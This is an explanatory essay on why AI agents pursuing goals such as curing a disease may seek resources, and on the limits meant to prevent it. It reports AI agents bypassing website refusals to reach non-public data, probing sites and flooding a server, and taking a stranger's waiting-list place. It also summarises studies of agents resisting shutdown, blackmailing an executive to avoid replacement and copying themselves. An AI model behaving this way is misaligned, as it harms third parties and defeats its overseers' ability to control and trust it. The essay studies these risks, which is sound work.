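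If each test costs a tenth as much, the agent orders 77 and reaches a 98% chance of success. Every tenfold fall in the cost of a test adds about 45 tests, and so does every tenfold rise in the value of the cure. This is fairly reassuring, because even an agent that valued the cure a thousand times more highly would order only 167. That number may be more realistic, because valuing the cure at the cost of 100 candidates puts it at about $13 billion, using the rough $134 million per candidate that follows from Deloitte's figure, and that is low for curing a common disease.

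Charging the agent for tests gives it a reason to look for cheaper ones. At full price, its 32 tests leave it a net gain worth about 49 tests, and at a tenth of the price the net gain is about 90. Access to the cheap supply is therefore worth about 42 tests to the agent, more than it would have spent in total at full price. A contract laboratory with spare capacity might offer a lawful discount. Using someone else's laboratory time without paying is cheaper still if the agent counts only its own bill, and at a price of zero the agent again wants every test it can get. The charge therefore has to cover what other people lose, which is much harder to measure than the amount on an invoice.

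The figure of 32 also depends on the agent ordering all its tests in advance. If it can wait for each result, then after 32 independent failures the 33rd candidate still has a 5% chance of working, which is worth five times the price of the test, so the agent carries on until a candidate works. It needs only twenty tests on average, but no run of failures makes it stop. The agent can give up, however, if it doubts the science. If all the candidates depend on one uncertain theory, with the same odds as in the earlier example, each failure makes the theory less likely, and the agent gives up after 21 failures. If each test costs a tenth as much, it gives up after 44.

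### Good enough

The makers might instead ask for a 90% chance of a cure and give no credit for more. Forty-five candidates are enough, so a 46th is worth nothing to the agent. Such an agent is a *satisficer*, which accepts any option that meets a set standard.

But a plan to test 500 candidates also clears 90%, and so does a plan that starts by taking over the crop laboratory across the road. The standard allows any of these plans, so the agent's behaviour depends on how it breaks ties, which satisficers face constantly and maximisers rarely do. If it prefers the adequate plan that uses the fewest resources, it tests 45. If it takes the first adequate plan it finds, the result depends on where its search begins.

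Stuart Armstrong, a mathematician who works on AI safety, made a stronger objection in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011). He argued that if a satisficer can rewrite itself, its easiest way to meet its standard may be to become a maximiser. A maximiser always makes the decision with the best expected result, so it does at least as well as a satisficer would, and changing a decision rule may be simpler than planning a cure.

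One reader of the post gave the example of Sally, who wants an expected nine paperclips and is about to appear on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and then ten if she turns down the nine. A satisficer would accept the nine, so before the toss she expects 8.5, which is below her standard. A maximiser would hold out for ten and so expect nine. Sally therefore does better by becoming a maximiser before she goes on stage.

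The argument has little force against an agent that can already meet its standard. A satisficer that needs a 90% chance of success gains nothing by rewriting itself if it has 45 candidates and the money to test them all. If it can pay for only 20 tests, its chance is 64%, and it has as much reason as any other agent to find more money. A developer who wants the standard to work should therefore make sure the agent can reach it with what it has.

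Capping the result doesn't help the way capping the probability does. A disease only needs curing once, but that doesn't stop the agent from testing. Arbital describes a machine whose only goal is to keep one button pressed. It could always make that slightly more probable by using up one more star. Bostrom's 2014 book describes an agent that must make exactly one million paperclips. It could always recount them and build better counting equipment, because it would never be completely certain of the number.

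Repeated clinical trials shrink this kind of doubt quickly. If a trial passes a working drug 90% of the time and a useless one 5% of the time, a candidate that starts with a 5% chance of working has a 49% chance after passing once, 94% after passing twice, 99.7% after three passes and 99.98% after four. An agent that needs only 99% confidence stops after the third trial, while one that needs certainty will always have some use for another few thousand volunteers.

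Even with that standard, the wording matters. One of Armstrong's readers suggested requiring the agent never to let its expected success fall below the threshold. Armstrong replied that such an agent would blind itself or switch itself off as soon as it reached the threshold, because new information could push its expected success back down. A medical agent with that instruction would have the same reason to avoid reading safety reports.

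### A fixed budget

A cap of 20 candidates leaves the agent with a 64% chance of a cure. If the cap covers only its makers' money, the agent can improve its chances by raising money elsewhere. Outside money for another 25 candidates would raise the chance to 90%. The makers might welcome an honest grant application, but the cap doesn't limit the project's size, and the agent could gain the same 26 percentage points from a dishonest one.

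A cap on money also makes other resources more valuable. Suppose a set of patient records would double each candidate's chance of success from 5% to 10%. For an agent with 45 candidates, the records raise the chance of a cure by 9 points, from 90% to 99%. For an agent whose budget limits it to 20, they raise it by 24 points, from 64% to 88%. The tighter budget gives the agent a stronger incentive to get the records, and a hospital that holds them may not know the budget exists.

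### A deadline

An agent that tests up to 45 candidates one at a time, stopping when it finds a cure, runs 18 tests on average. An agent in a hurry would test all 45 at once, which gives the same 90% chance of a cure but takes two and a half times as many tests and enough laboratory space to run them side by side. "As soon as possible" is the worst kind of deadline, because it rewards speed without setting a date for the work to stop.

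A fixed date works differently. The table shows what a second laboratory would add if, as before, each can test five candidates a year.

| Deadline | Chance of a cure with one laboratory | With two | Gain from the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 23% | 40% | 17 points |
| 3 years | 54% | 79% | 25 points |
| 10 years | 92% | 99% | 7 points |

With no deadline, the second laboratory only saves time. The incentive to acquire it is greatest with a deadline of around three years, which is long enough to use the laboratory but too short to finish the work without it. A deadline of six months would remove the incentive completely, because no round of tests could finish. A deadline also helps if it is shorter than the time needed to acquire resources. For example, an agent that must report in eighteen months has no reason to start building a laboratory that takes two years to complete.

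Developers can also shorten an agent's horizon in training. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes training that makes no updates based on outcomes beyond a limited period, so the agent has no incentive to learn elaborate plans. It cites experiments by Farquhar and colleagues, who combined this with human approval of each step and found that it could prevent language agents from cheating in ways that take several steps, including in a programming task where the agent writes tests and then the code that has to pass them. An agent that chose its own success criterion for a drug trial and then ran the trial could cheat in much the same way. The weakness for medicine is that the whole search takes years, so people would have to judge which early steps are promising, and their judgment would limit how good the search could be.

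### Choosing at random from the better plans

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an agent that optimises less hard, called a *quantilizer*. It starts with a list of actions weighted by how likely a person would be to take them, ranks them by how well they serve its goal, and picks at random from, say, the top 10% or 1%. *New paper* (2015), MIRI's summary of her work, gives the example of reducing cancer by making people ill with something else. If a person would find that plan bizarre, a quantilizer is unlikely to choose it, even if a badly written goal gives it a high score.

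The guarantee holds because an agent that picks from the top fraction *q* can take any given action at most 1/*q* times as often as people would. Suppose half of all human research teams would test 10 candidates, 40% would test 20, 9.9% would test 50, and the remaining one in a thousand would take over the neighbours' laboratory and test 100.

| Agent | Chance of a cure | Chance that it takes over the laboratory |
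|---|---|---|
| Copies the human teams | 55% | 0.1% |
| Picks from the top 10% | 92.4% | 1% |
| Picks from the top 1% | 93.0% | 10% |
| Maximiser | 99.4% | 100% |

The mild version gets most of the benefit with a 1% risk, while the stricter one raises the risk to 10% for an extra 0.6 points. Taylor's design also addresses Armstrong's objection, because few people would hand the work to a maximiser.

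The 1% risk applies to a single decision, and a drug project involves thousands. After a hundred independent decisions that each carry this risk, the chance that the agent has taken over a laboratory at least once is 63%. If a scheme takes several steps and the agent picks from the top 10% at each, every step can make the scheme up to ten times as likely, so a five-step theft could become up to 100,000 times as likely as it is among people. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games and depend heavily on the choice of the human distribution.

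*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the method to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple, which is probably safe. It also raises the problem of where to get a heap that can be trusted. A record of what drug companies have done would include some fraud.

*How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) works out when the guarantee holds. It divides what a designer wants into the written goal and a part left out of it. If the left-out part can only make things worse, a quantilizer's true performance is at least its average score on the written goal minus *k*/*q*, where *k* is the average unrecorded harm in the human examples. No other strategy offers a better guarantee in that case. If the left-out part could be good without limit, either copying people or plain maximising gives a better guarantee. Quantilization therefore suits a goal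 that omits a possible harm, such as Russell's instruction that left out consent, better than one that omits a large benefit.

He also ran experiments with three small games. In one, a simulated one-legged robot was meant to hop forward but was scored for leaning, so the maximiser leaned until it fell over. In another, a car was rewarded for moving right when it needed to reach a finish line. The third was a pinball game in which trapping the ball against the bumpers ran up the score. Quantilizers outperformed the maximisers in all three. They clearly beat agents that copied human players only in the hopping game, when picking from the top 1%, and did somewhat worse than those agents in the other two. The paper's abstract slightly overstates these results by reporting that quantilization beat the baselines.

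*When to use quantilization* recommends the method for tasks where doing a small factor better than a person is enough. Testing a known family of compounds well could be such a task, but curing a disease that nobody understands would not be. The cure may depend on a plan that people would almost never come up with, and a quantilizer can raise that plan's probability only by the same limited factor. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* also expresses doubt about restricting all of an agent's planning. It predicts a "significant performance cost" that the added safety would not justify.

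A weaker kind of optimisation does not by itself defeat the counting arguments either. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends those arguments to many other decision-making methods, and Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), analyses quantilizers. Thorstad's objection about rearranged goals also applies to these results, since they too count the goals an agent might have had.

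### Penalties for side effects

Turner's own remedy was a penalty. For each action, the agent estimates how well it could achieve a set of other goals afterwards, and how well it could have achieved them if it had done nothing. It subtracts the size of the difference from its reward:

reward for the main goal − λ × average change in ability to achieve the other goals

The constant λ (lambda) sets the weight of the penalty. In experiments with a simulated world, Turner and his co-authors found that one randomly generated extra goal was enough to make agents avoid many side effects, with a modest loss of performance on the main task.

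For an agent seeking a cure, the penalty distinguishes sensibly between renting a laboratory and buying one. Sending twenty compounds to a contract laboratory leaves the agent about as able to do other things as before, while buying the laboratory makes it more able to make perfume or poison. If the purchase would add 26 points to the chance of a cure and 10 points to the agent's average ability at other things, any λ above 2.6 makes renting more attractive. The penalty applies wherever the money comes from, which fixes the main fault of a budget. But λ has to be higher when the agent stands to gain more, and a developer who doesn't know how much it stands to gain can't be sure that the penalty is high enough.

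Because a cure changes the world enormously, a cruder penalty that counted every departure from what would have happened anyway would discourage the agent from curing anybody. It could even give the agent a reason to cancel out its success, such as by letting the people it had saved die of something else. Turner's version mostly avoids this because it measures the agent's own abilities. But the agent could set up a separate program with its own money and laboratories, and the penalty may not count what that program can do. Arbital describes a general tendency called the *nearest unblocked strategy*, in which a capable agent responds to a ban on one plan by turning to the most similar plan that its makers forgot to rule out. For example, an agent that has to keep its off switch may build successors without one.

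According to Arbital, an agent can be expected to acquire only the minimum resources its task needs if it has both an impact penalty and goals that take limited effort within a limited region of space and time. According to the same page, engineers would have to build such an agent deliberately, and if they failed, they would get the default kind.

### Not minding when the work ends

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) describes an earlier theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley about an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone, press it, or try to prevent anyone from pressing it. Under six assumptions about the agent's preferences, if it prefers what it expects to happen while it stays on, it will reliably try to prevent the button from being pressed. Suppose an agent's ten remaining candidates give it a 40% chance of finding a cure, and it expects a 20% chance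 that someone will switch it off before it tests them. Cutting that risk to 5% would raise its overall chance of finding a cure from 32% to 38%.

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training agents to have preferences only between courses of events of the same length. The agent may prefer a two-year project that finds a cure to a two-year project that doesn't, but it has no preference between a two-year project and a five-year one. With some other conditions, this makes the agent pursue its goal as well as it can while ignoring how likely each length is. It would then have no reason to use resources to avoid being shut down.

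To train this, researchers penalise an agent for repeatedly choosing the same length. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to both reinforcement-learning agents and language models. In one small grid, agents collect coins and can press a button that makes the game longer. The trained agents chose almost evenly between the lengths and collected nearly as many coins as possible for each.

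Thorstad objects that an agent often ought to prefer more time. If a laboratory tests five candidates a year, a two-year project has a 40% chance of finding a cure and a five-year project has a 72% chance. Suppose the agent could get the longer project by filing a routine form. A perfectly neutral agent would file it half the time, for an average chance of 56%, and the loss compared with always filing grows as the extra years become more valuable. A manager could file the form instead. That probably suits a drug project, where the people paying usually expect to decide how long it lasts, but it would be a nuisance when the agent has to make hundreds of such choices a day.

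Thornley's proposal is about shutdown, and it leaves almost all of the incentive to gather resources in place. In a two-year project, a second laboratory still raises the chance of a cure from 40% to 64%, so the agent has as much reason to acquire one as before. The proposal removes only the reasons to acquire things that would help the agent keep running, such as spare copies of itself. If the agent collects too much of anything else, people could intervene, because it would not resist being switched off.

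Thorstad thinks there may be less to fix. He compares an agent to his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting in the street than leave it, but drops it when asked. The dog doesn't always do what he wants, he writes, but won't eat him. Similarly, an agent may want to keep running, all else being equal, and still stop on request, either because it cares what people want or because it takes the request as evidence that something is going badly wrong.

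That seems a fair reply to the claim that agents would resist shutdown on the way to a catastrophe, but it works less well for ordinary disputes about a cure. Officials stop medical projects for many reasons, including paperwork, so a request to stop is weak evidence that patients are in danger. An agent confident in its drug might conclude that the official was mistaken.

### Inside the goal or outside it

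Each of these limits can be imposed from outside or built into the agent's goal. A developer who empties the account or cuts off access imposes a limit from outside, which leaves the agent's goal of finding a cure unchanged. The table shows how much the agent gains by exceeding an outside limit by one step. If the limit were part of its goal, the gain would be zero in every row.

| Limit | Outer form | What one step past it is worth to the agent | Inner form |
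|---|---|---|---|
| Budget for 20 tests | The account runs out | 1.8 points for one more test | A cure that took a 21st test counts for nothing |
| Three years, one laboratory | The developer switches the agent off | 10 points for one more year | A cure after three years counts for nothing |
| 90% is enough | A manager cancels further orders | 0.5 points for one more test | A higher chance counts no better |

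One of Armstrong's readers illustrated a limit outside an agent's goals with a man who wants as much money as possible and obeys the law, but can exempt himself from it whenever he likes. He will obey it only until exempting himself would make him more money. The reader wrote that such a limit is "an unnecessary imposition" for an agent like this.

Inner limits can be unattractive. An agent limited to 20 tests that gave no value to a cure found on the 21st would throw the cure away. Few developers would want that, and it would be hard to train into an agent that had learned to care about patients. A softer form is a rule to use only what someone has granted. The agent still wants the cure but rejects any plan that goes outside that scope, and if the 21st test needs a new grant, it asks for one.

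This is close to how a decent employee behaves, and it deals with the idle computers and borrowed records of the previous section. But it doesn't lower the value of having more. Permission to test 25 extra candidates is worth 26 points to the agent, as much as stealing the means to test them would have been, so the agent now has an incentive to persuade people to grant it more. It could do so by reporting good results accurately or by exaggerating them. To rule out exaggeration, the rule has to count a grant only if the person who made it knew the relevant facts and the agent did nothing to mislead them. Fixing the grant permanently at the start would remove the reason to persuade as well, but then the agent would never mention that a promising drug needed more money.

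An inner limit can also misgeneralise, meaning that the agent learns a different limit from the one its makers meant. Thorstad discusses a pessimistic model by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, which assumes that every goal that does perfectly well in training is equally likely to be the one the agent learned. Under that assumption, even if an agent had always respected its budget in training, we could not infer what it would do with a gift of computing time from a stranger. Thorstad finds the assumption implausible. He argues that someone who has learned not to steal garden snakes will not steal an unattended albino snake just because it is the first they have seen, and that leading AI systems generalise in the same way.

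He is probably right about plain theft. The hard cases for a medical agent are those where well-meaning people would disagree about what the limit covers, such as whether consent to research on heart disease extends to Parkinson's, or whether a free trial of a laboratory service counts as spending. Training on clear cases can't settle these, because the trainers haven't settled them either.

### When scoping works

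A limit reduces the incentive to acquire resources most when the agent can finish the task with what it already has. In the earlier example, the agent is told to test forty compounds and report by June. If it expects a 98% chance of finishing on time, control of every laboratory in the country could raise that chance by at most two percentage points. A spare freezer might still help by saving the samples in a power cut, but a small penalty for acquiring resources is enough to cancel that incentive. If the same agent had money for forty tests but an open-ended instruction to find a cure, more resources could still raise its chance of success by 13 points.

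Outer limits also work if breaking them is risky enough. If an agent with 20 candidates could reach 45 by breaking its cap, but would lose the whole project if caught, it has nothing to gain once the chance of getting caught exceeds 29%. A well-funded agent accepts less risk, as the earlier table showed, so a developer can make a limit more effective by giving the agent a larger grant as well as by watching it more closely, much as firms pay cash handlers well to discourage theft.

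In practice a developer would want both inner and outer limits, because they fail for different reasons. An agent may learn an inner limit slightly different from the one its makers meant, and a locked database would still help protect the records in that case. If the agent could get round the lock, it would still leave the records alone as long as its goal was to use only what it had permission to use.

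## What have AI agents done when a task met a barrier?

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent was looking for figures on Australian public spending on medicines. When a government website refused some of its requests, the agent bypassed the refusal and accessed files that were not meant to be public. Its task was much smaller than curing a disease and could be finished. The case is a real example of an agent meeting a limit that was not part of its goal and that blocked something it needed.

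### The Medicare portal

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline of the breach, based on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government tabled in parliament in November. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public medical data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to Services Australia, which administers Medicare, the country's public health insurance system, and also ran a separate portal where researchers could look up aggregate statistics. The agent retrieved both public and non-public data from that portal.

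Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, said the agent chose to "scale the fence" after the portal refused it certain information. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, published when the news broke in September, also quotes the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, who said the portal had clearly been telling the agent no. That report dates the access to 18 June, while the later timeline puts it between 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian time. It was still 18 June in California, so the two dates probably refer to the same hour.

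The agent was in an internal evaluation in which OpenAI's models tried to look up answers to questions about Australia. Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) adds that the model was for internal use only and lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's public products.

OpenAI said the agent had seen aggregate health statistics and internal file names. In its email to Services Australia, quoted in the timeline, the company added that the agent had read parts of the portal's program files and settings and created a small test file. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, personal information or credentials, deleted anything or set up lasting access. Albanese also said that personal details did not appear to be affected. But the portal held only aggregate data, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took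 ‘way too long’*, so the incident is poor evidence that the agent would have left patient records alone.

Some security researchers doubted that the agent had needed to break in. *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* (Alexander Martin, 2026) described a review of archived copies of the site, which suggested that the portal itself might have been sending visitors to the data. Neither OpenAI nor the government had released the agent's activity logs at that point. Three days later, in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI accepted that its models had used Australian government websites in ways they were not authorised to. The tabled documents show that Services Australia staff had confirmed a vulnerability on 15 September. A badly built site may have made the access easy, but it is still an open question whether the agent should have stopped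 when the portal refused it.

Nobody noticed the incident at the time. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, 54 days later, during a review of billions of training and evaluation runs. The team began the review after the Hugging Face incident in July, in which, according to SBS's *'Literally terrifying'*, an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked another company's platform. OpenAI took another 29 days to tell the Australian government, and said it had spent that time "validating and investigating the facts".

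The notice was an email, sent at 2.42 am on 10 September to an address where members of the public report security flaws. Services Australia checks that inbox once a day, and its staff first saw the message almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived. Marles had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in September, about a week before the government received formal notice. Albanese called the delay unacceptable and wanted to know why the government's systems had missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

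Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised in person to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, he called the breaches accidental and "not super sophisticated". He said the company had learned to inform people even when it had only part of the story, and that it was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025.

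On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of an urgent review. Renju Jose reported for Reuters, in *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, that AI companies will have to report breaches and misaligned behaviour, and that a new regulator will be able to evaluate models and impose penalties. The government plans to put the rules before parliament in 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic had both told the inquiry that they would welcome a legal duty to report, and acknowledged that they could currently choose whether to notify anyone.

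The review also asked officials to consider making it a criminal offence, in future cases, to fail to prevent harm by an AI model. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the agent broke no current law, and that the federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. Companies that report promptly can expect some protection from penalties. This is sensible, because a company that faces the full penalty for confessing has a reason to stay quiet, like the agent in the earlier example that had already used the records without permission.

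### A small task and a refusal

Limits work best on an agent that can finish its task with what it already has. The Medicare agent apparently couldn't, because the public pages didn't have the figures it needed, which seemed to be somewhere it had been refused access.

Suppose an agent gets credit only for a correct answer, and being caught going past a refusal would only end the attempt. If it has a 10% chance of answering correctly from public pages and a 90% chance with the restricted figures, it does better by going past the refusal unless the chance of being caught is above about 89%. The percentages are invented, but they illustrate why a small task need not make an agent cautious. An agent with one question to answer has almost nothing to lose, unlike an agent with a promising drug in its final trial, which could lose years of work.

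The threat of discovery would have done little to restrain such an agent, because OpenAI recorded the access 54 days later, long after the answer could have mattered. The threat of punishment restrains an agent only if somebody notices while the agent still has something at stake. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests, and that an alarm sounds if one uses the internet in an unexpected way. Infobae reports that he credited this monitoring with letting the company tell the New South Wales government about another improper access within 48 hours. That is much faster than 83 days, but a warning after the access doesn't prevent it.

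The agent may not have weighed any risks. As in the earlier example of the locked database, training that rewards results may have taught it to treat a refusal like any other failed search. Its behavior would look the same from outside in either case, but closer monitoring might deter an agent that weighs risks, while one acting out of habit needs different training.

The case is good evidence that an agent can take data without permission even when its task is a bounded one in health research and its developer presumably wanted only an answer. The data was useful for the task in the way step 3 of the argument describes. The agent acted on that usefulness, which goes somewhat beyond what Thorstad calls Goal Realization.

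But the agent had no open-ended goal, and there are no reports that it kept resources or gained influence over anybody. OpenAI found that it set up no lasting access, which an agent gathering resources for later would have valued. This is only weak reassurance, because an agent with one question to answer has no later use for access. We would expect it not to keep access whether or not it would hoard data during a five-year drug project.

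### Other agents, other refusals

Engadget's *OpenAI's agent hacked into an Australian government website* describes two similar incidents before the Medicare one, which Transluce, a nonprofit research lab that studies AI systems, identified. On 25 and 26 May an OpenAI agent tried to get photographs of a historic tuberculosis treatment centre from a digital library at the University of New Mexico. When it couldn't, it looked for weaknesses in the site, and after failing to break in it flooded the university's server with requests. On 28 May another agent sent a query to Data USA, a site that presents information from American federal agencies. When the query failed, the agent probed the site for vulnerabilities, apparently without success.

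In three unrelated tasks, involving old photographs, federal data and medicine spending, agents that were missing data tried to get past whatever was in the way. Agents with different goals tended towards the same instrumental step, as the instrumental convergence argument predicts. But all three agents came from one company and probably shared much of their training, so a common fault in that training would explain the pattern equally well. ITPro describes the Medicare breach as one of a series of incidents involving OpenAI and other developers, which makes a fault peculiar to one company less likely to be the whole explanation.

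In a smaller case, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's electronic intelligence and cyber security agency, described an AI agent that removed another customer from a waiting list to achieve what its user had asked for. The user had not explicitly approved the method, and the agent could not undo it. The agency treated the incident as an example of specification gaming, in which a system technically meets an objective in a way that conflicts with what the person meant. A place on a list is a resource, and the agent helped its user by taking one from someone else. An agent trying to enrol a patient in a clinical trial with few places could do the same thing.

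Known incidents don't show how often agents behave this way. Only a handful are known among billions of runs, but most of those runs probably never met a refusal, and OpenAI was still searching its records. The useful figure would be the share of refusals that agents bypassed. Even a low share could matter in a long project, where small risks add up as they did for the quantilizer.

Good behaviour is harder to find in the record because people rarely report on an agent that met a refusal and stopped. Dave Orr, who leads safeguards at Anthropic, told the Sydney hearing that his company had searched hundreds of millions of conversation records and found no similar cases on Australian sites. This is useful evidence, but it comes from the company itself, covers only one country's websites, and depends on the search being able to recognise a breach.

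In September Marles said that OpenAI's models had also visited three other sites, belonging to the Institute of Health and Welfare, the crime statistics bureau of New South Wales and the Victorian health department. He called the visits "entirely normal" and said the models had accessed only public information. But the tabled documents describe the failed attempt to get non-public data from the institute, and the premier of New South Wales has said that an OpenAI agent got into one of the crime bureau's research databases. Early assurances that an agent stayed within its scope deserve some caution, because the people giving them may not yet have the full record.

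### Putting the barrier there on purpose

Accidents don't allow controlled comparisons, so researchers have also built situations in which an agent must choose between completing its task and respecting a limit. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, argues in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* that tests should examine the methods agents use as well as whether they finish.

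Yufei He and colleagues (2025) tested directly for instrumental goals in *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer*. Their benchmark, InstrumentalEval, contains more than seventy written tasks that give a model an opportunity to, for example, avoid shutdown or copy itself. Another language model judges whether each reply pursues an instrumental goal. In one case, a model told to make money set out to copy itself.

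The researchers expected the behaviour to be more common in models trained heavily by direct reward for reaching a goal, such as OpenAI's o1, than in models trained mainly on human ratings of their answers. It appeared in about 43% of replies from the first group and 21% from the second. This fits the worry that reward-based training strengthens whatever behaviour reaches the goal. With so few tasks, chance could easily shift one model's rate by ten percentage points, but the gap between the groups is larger than that.

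The benchmark mostly records what a model writes, and a model that writes a plan to copy itself may be continuing a story that the prompt began. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (Hoscilowicz, 2026) found that the result depends on the wording. When a short passage encouraging instrumental behaviour was added to the tasks, one version of Qwen3, an openly available model from Alibaba, pursued instrumental goals in about 82% of them. With a passage discouraging it, the figure was about 3%.

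The 3% could reassure developers, since it suggests that a plainly written limit has a large effect. The 82% is a reason to phrase medical goals carefully. A desperate patient or an ambitious executive might well type "Find a cure whatever it takes", which resembles the encouraging passage. Both numbers describe a reply to a single prompt, but an agent working on a drug might take thousands of steps between reading an instruction and meeting the situation it covers.

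Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested 16 models from several developers. Each managed the email of an invented company, usually with a harmless goal such as promoting American industry. In the main experiment, the model learned from the emails that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and was having an affair. It could do nothing or use the affair to blackmail him. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

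Anthropic then varied the situation to find out which parts mattered. Some models behaved badly when threatened with replacement, even when the company's plans didn't conflict with their goal. A conflict over goals without the threat also led to bad behaviour. When the researchers removed both, the models did not behave badly. In another version, a model could get a promise of safety or progress towards its goal by leaking confidential documents to a competitor. All 16 models leaked them at least some of the time.

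Blackmail in this study was an attempt to influence the person who controlled the agent's future. An agent trying to cure a disease would face a similar choice if it learned something embarrassing about the official reviewing its drug. When Anthropic explicitly told the models not to endanger people or use personal information as leverage, Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate fell from 96% to 37%, which is still far too high for use in a hospital.

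The experiment can be criticized as contrived. The researchers put the affair and the replacement in the same small batch of emails and closed off the ordinary ways of objecting, so blackmail was close to the only thing a model could do to protect itself. Anthropic acknowledged this and said it knew of no such blackmail in real use. Models may also have noticed that the situation was contrived. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in about 55% of the runs where it wrote that it thought the situation was real, compared with about 6.5% of those where it wrote that it was probably being tested. The study may therefore understate how often the model would use blackmail in a real situation, though the model's remarks are an imperfect guide to whether it had recognized the test.

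In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield and colleagues (2025), many of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, criticised research on scheming AI by comparing it with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. Those researchers relied on striking anecdotes and read human traits into their animals. Blackmail at a fictional company is open to the same criticism. It makes a vivid story, and a model trained on a lot of fiction may be continuing a familiar plot.

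The Medicare incident weakens the criticism somewhat, because nobody scripted it. The agent tried to get data that its task seemed to need, and there is no report that it threatened anyone. Tests in which a model simply has a task to finish may therefore be more informative about how agents behave in real work than tests about affairs and betrayal.

In *Shutdown Resistance in Reasoning Models* (2025), Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, gave models a short series of easy maths problems. Partway through, each model learned that the computer would shut down when it asked for the next problem. Its instructions were to let that happen. Some models prevented the shutdown even though their task was small and bounded. In the first results, OpenAI's codex-mini did so in 12 of 100 runs, o3 in 7 and o4-mini in 1. The Claude, Gemini and Grok models in the test always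 complied when they had that instruction.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind examined the same set-up in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). The reasoning they read seemed aimed at completing the problems and showed no sign that the model valued its own survival. When they stated explicitly that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the problems, the models complied every time. If that generalises, many barriers fail because an agent has two instructions and misjudges which one takes priority. A medical agent told to "complete the analysis" and "respect access rules" would need to know which instruction to follow when they conflict.

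Newer models have done better on the Anthropic test. The company has reported that its Claude models, starting with Haiku 4.5 in October 2025, never blackmail anyone in it. Those models were trained to avoid this kind of failure, and the scenario had been public for months. The result is useful, but a hospital would learn more from a test that neither the model nor its trainers had seen before.

### What developers tell their models

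The current version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes the character and conduct the company hopes Claude will have. In it, Anthropic looks forward to people and AI systems ending diseases that have afflicted us for thousands of years. The company also wants Claude to stay within what people have asked and authorised it to do, take good care of any access they have given it, not seek power in unauthorised ways, and be willing to refuse power it shouldn't have.

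One passage in Anthropic's guidance for Claude fits the Medicare case almost exactly. Anthropic expects Claude to run into obstacles regularly during long tasks, such as a failed test or a denied permission. It asks Claude to be especially wary of concluding that a safeguard doesn't apply to the case at hand, and says it is much better to report that the task can't be done as specified than to get around the safeguard.

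The constitution also asks Claude to avoid acting outside human control even when doing so would be ethical and good. It accepts the loss of some good outcomes because nobody can yet verify an AI system's judgment well enough to rely on it. This rule would apply to the agent with ordinary scruples that was tempted to use medical records before the committee approved them. Anthropic would want that agent to wait, or to press the committee to decide sooner.

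Versions of OpenAI's Model Spec published since the autumn of 2025 require an agent with a lot of independence to work within an agreed scope of autonomy. The scope covers which smaller goals the agent may pursue, which side effects and costs are acceptable, when it must stop or check with someone, and whether it may acquire new resources or start other agents to help. A research team could use that list to write the instructions for a drug project, and would have to decide in advance whether its agent may apply for grants.

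The Model Spec also forbids models from adopting extra goals as ends in themselves, such as accumulating computing power, data, credentials or other resources. That rule alone would miss most of the behavior that instrumental convergence predicts, because an agent seeking a cure collects data only as a means, but the requirement of an agreed scope covers that agent too.

Neither document controls a model directly. Developers train models towards these rules, but people dispute whether a model comes to care about a rule as well as understand it, as the discussion of single-minded agents described. The Medicare agent did something that OpenAI's published rules plainly discourage. It was an internal model without the usual safeguards, so its behavior is better evidence about OpenAI's training and testing at the time than about how well a finished product follows the Model Spec.

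OpenAI had planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October 2026. On 28 September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* that the company had shelved the release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. The decision suggests that OpenAI's tests can now catch this failure before a model reaches customers, but also that the failure persisted in one of the company's newest models, months after the Medicare breach and despite the written rules.

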